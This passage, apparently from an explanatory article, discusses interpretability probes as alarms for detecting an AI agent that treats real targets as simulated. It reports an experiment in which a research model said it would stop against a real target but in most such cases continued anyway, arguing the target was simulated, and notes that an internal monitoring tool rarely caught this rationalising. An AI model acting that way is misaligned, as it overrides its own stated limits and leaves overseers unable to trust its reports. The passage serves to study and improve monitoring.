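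The probe might just learn to detect the word "simulate" in the prompt. To rule this out, the designer would need to test it on calls with nearly identical text that differ in whether the model means to carry them out. Even a good probe would miss a stored plan that the agent now intends to carry out.

Anthropic's results with internal tools suggest that a probe would work better as an extra alarm than as a gate. In one experiment, Anthropic asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model said it wouldn't in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The tool that describes internal activity in words found stable signs of rationalising in only 10 of the 210, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. An alarm from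 such a tool may therefore be informative, but the lack of one doesn't show that the model isn't rationalising.

Probes also require access to the model's internal activity. The model's developer has that access, as does anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers, but a shop that uses a commercial model through its provider's interface usually doesn't.
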